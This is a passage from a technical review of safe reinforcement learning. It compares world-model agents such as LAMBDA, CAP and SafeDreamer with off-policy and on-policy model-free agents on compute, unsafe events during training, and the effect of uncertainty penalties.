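Training LAMBDA for 1 million steps took about 18 hours on one GPU. It generated 12 million imagined steps per episode, or about 12 billion in total, which is 12,000 for every real step. Yarden As and colleagues estimate that 1 million steps with the Point robot would take only about 30 minutes in the real world. At that speed, even the 10 million steps of a model-free agent would take less than six hours.

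So for a robot this fast, learning a world model does not necessarily shorten training. Its advantage is that the robot has fewer chances to break something and needs less supervision. CAP took about 10 hours per run on similar hardware, and a single run of SMBPO took up to 72 hours.

A model-free agent can also use more computation to save real steps by training more often on stored data. CAL, for example, originally made 20 updates for every real step. Li and colleagues used only one because, with costs of 0 or 1, frequent updates quickly made the policy so cautious that it stopped improving its reward. Neither their paper nor those on LAMBDA, CAP and SafeDreamer compare agents with and without a world model at equal computation.

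### Model-free agents that reuse their data

The model-free agents in the LAMBDA, CAP and SafeDreamer experiments are all on-policy, so they learn only from data collected with their current policy and then discard it. Agents with a world model keep all their data and train on it repeatedly, but model-free off-policy agents do this too. Comparisons with on-policy agents therefore don't separate the benefit of a world model from the benefit of reusing old data.

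The driving experiments of Li and colleagues show how large the second benefit can be. The table compares the earlier results for the off-policy agent COX-Q with those for CPPOPID, an on-policy agent, and SACLag, a basic off-policy agent with a Lagrange multiplier. As before, it counts collisions and off-road events in training and collisions in test drives.

| Scenario | Training: CPPOPID | Training: SACLag | Training: COX-Q | Test: CPPOPID | Test: SACLag | Test: COX-Q |
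|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3,697 | 1,570 | 1,665 | 331 | 194 | 99 |
| Intersection | 4,969 | 1,755 | 1,123 | 183 | 33 | 12 |
| T-junction | 5,513 | 1,965 | 1,794 | 195 | 55 | 21 |

Even the basic off-policy agent had 58% to 65% fewer unsafe events during training than the on-policy agent, which was a large gap even for single runs.

Li and colleagues ran their other experiments with ten seeds. In five navigation tasks, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy agents, and its costs fell below the limit in both training and tests. On-policy agents met the limit but earned much less reward. For robots with a speed limit, COX-Q also learned faster than on-policy agents and kept its training costs near or below the cost limit. The paper gives this cost limit as 5 in one place and 25 in another, so it's hard to tell how strict the test was.

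COX-Q is also partly pessimistic. In the navigation tasks, its five critics predict a range of outcomes, and it trains its policy on an upper bound for the average cost of the worst half. Pessimism about cost therefore doesn't require a world model.

It is unknown how much of the advantage of world models remains against agents like COX-Q. Li and colleagues left model-based agents out of their comparison because they considered such agents too different. The tenfold savings in the CAP experiments were relative to on-policy agents, and the gap to COX-Q is probably much smaller. Safe SLAC, which is off-policy and uses its latent model only to interpret images, earned more reward than LAMBDA in two tasks, so imagined rollouts are not always an advantage. They may help most where costs are rare, because COX-Q exceeded its cost limit on the navigation tasks, where its critics underestimated cost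 early in training.

### Separating pessimism from the model

Testing pessimism requires comparing two agents with the same world model and cost limit, only one of which adds a margin for uncertainty. Ma and colleagues made this comparison for CAP by setting its penalty scale to zero. The table also includes their results for a planner with a learned model and no cost limit.

| Agent | HalfCheetah: episodes over the limit | HalfCheetah: cost (limit 152) | Car-Racing: episodes over the limit | Car-Racing: cost (limit 0) |
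|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no cost limit | 79 of 100 | 344 | 194 of 200 | 202 |
| Model and cost limit | 80 of 100 | 198 | 184 of 200 | 9.3 |
| Model, cost limit and adaptive penalty | 1.7 of 100 | 144 | 93 of 200 | 0.4 |

Limiting the predicted cost greatly reduced the real cost, but hardly changed how often the agent exceeded the limit. If the model underestimates cost, an agent that aims for the limit will repeatedly exceed it slightly, and each such episode counts as a violation. In Car-Racing, this agent had more violations than the model-free FOCOPS in the same number of episodes. The uncertainty penalty accounts for nearly all of CAP's advantage in violations on HalfCheetah and most of it in Car-Racing.

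The other studies vary something else. SMBPO is most closely compared with MBPO, which uses the same kind of model but doesn't penalize predicted harm. MBPO learned about as quickly but had more violations. The penalty therefore made the agent safer, but neither agent adds a margin for uncertainty. Unlike SafeDreamer, DreamerV3 has no cost constraint. LAMBDA's ablation replaced both its pessimistic cost and its optimistic reward with averages at once. The closest parallel to CAP's test is the race-car experiment with SBSRL, where applying the limit to the critics' average led to higher costs.

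SafeDreamer reached very low costs with a strict budget and no margin for uncertainty. A stricter budget might also have replaced CAP's penalty, but Ma and colleagues did not test CAP without the penalty at a lower limit, such as 100 instead of 152. Without the penalty, its real cost was about 46 above the limit, so the lower limit might have kept the final policy's real cost within 152, at least on HalfCheetah. Such a test would show whether CAP needs an estimate of where its model is uncertain or only a larger margin.
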